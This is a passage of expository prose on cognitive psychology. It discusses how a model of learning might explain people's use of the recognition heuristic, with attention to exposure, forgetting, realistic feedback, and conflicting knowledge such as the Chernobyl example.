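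A more informative model would have to include the process that makes recognition useful. The learner would encounter city names at rates that depend on the city's size, as in the mediator model, and forget some of them, as in Schooler and Hertwig's model. She could recall facts only about cities she recognised. Her feedback would also have to be realistic. The networks are given the right answer after every pair, millions of times, which is far more feedback than people get about city populations.

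With such a model, researchers could study what a learner does when recognition and other knowledge disagree. A learner with plenty of storage might recognise Chernobyl and still choose the other city, because she had learned that accidents also make places famous. If limits on storage led a learner to ignore such knowledge, the recognition heuristic would be an approximation in the same way as the single-cue rule for aliens. If she ignored it even without such limits, because contrary facts are usually too weak or too rare to change the answer, the heuristic would reflect the structure of the environment more than limits on storage.

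People may be able to use the heuristic without first thinking of it as a rule. The students in Hoffrage's failed experiment were apparently using the unfamiliarity of some names as a cue before the researchers saw that this was possible. A model of how people acquire the heuristic may therefore need to explain how a habit of trusting familiar names forms and spreads to new questions, rather than how anyone thought of the rule.
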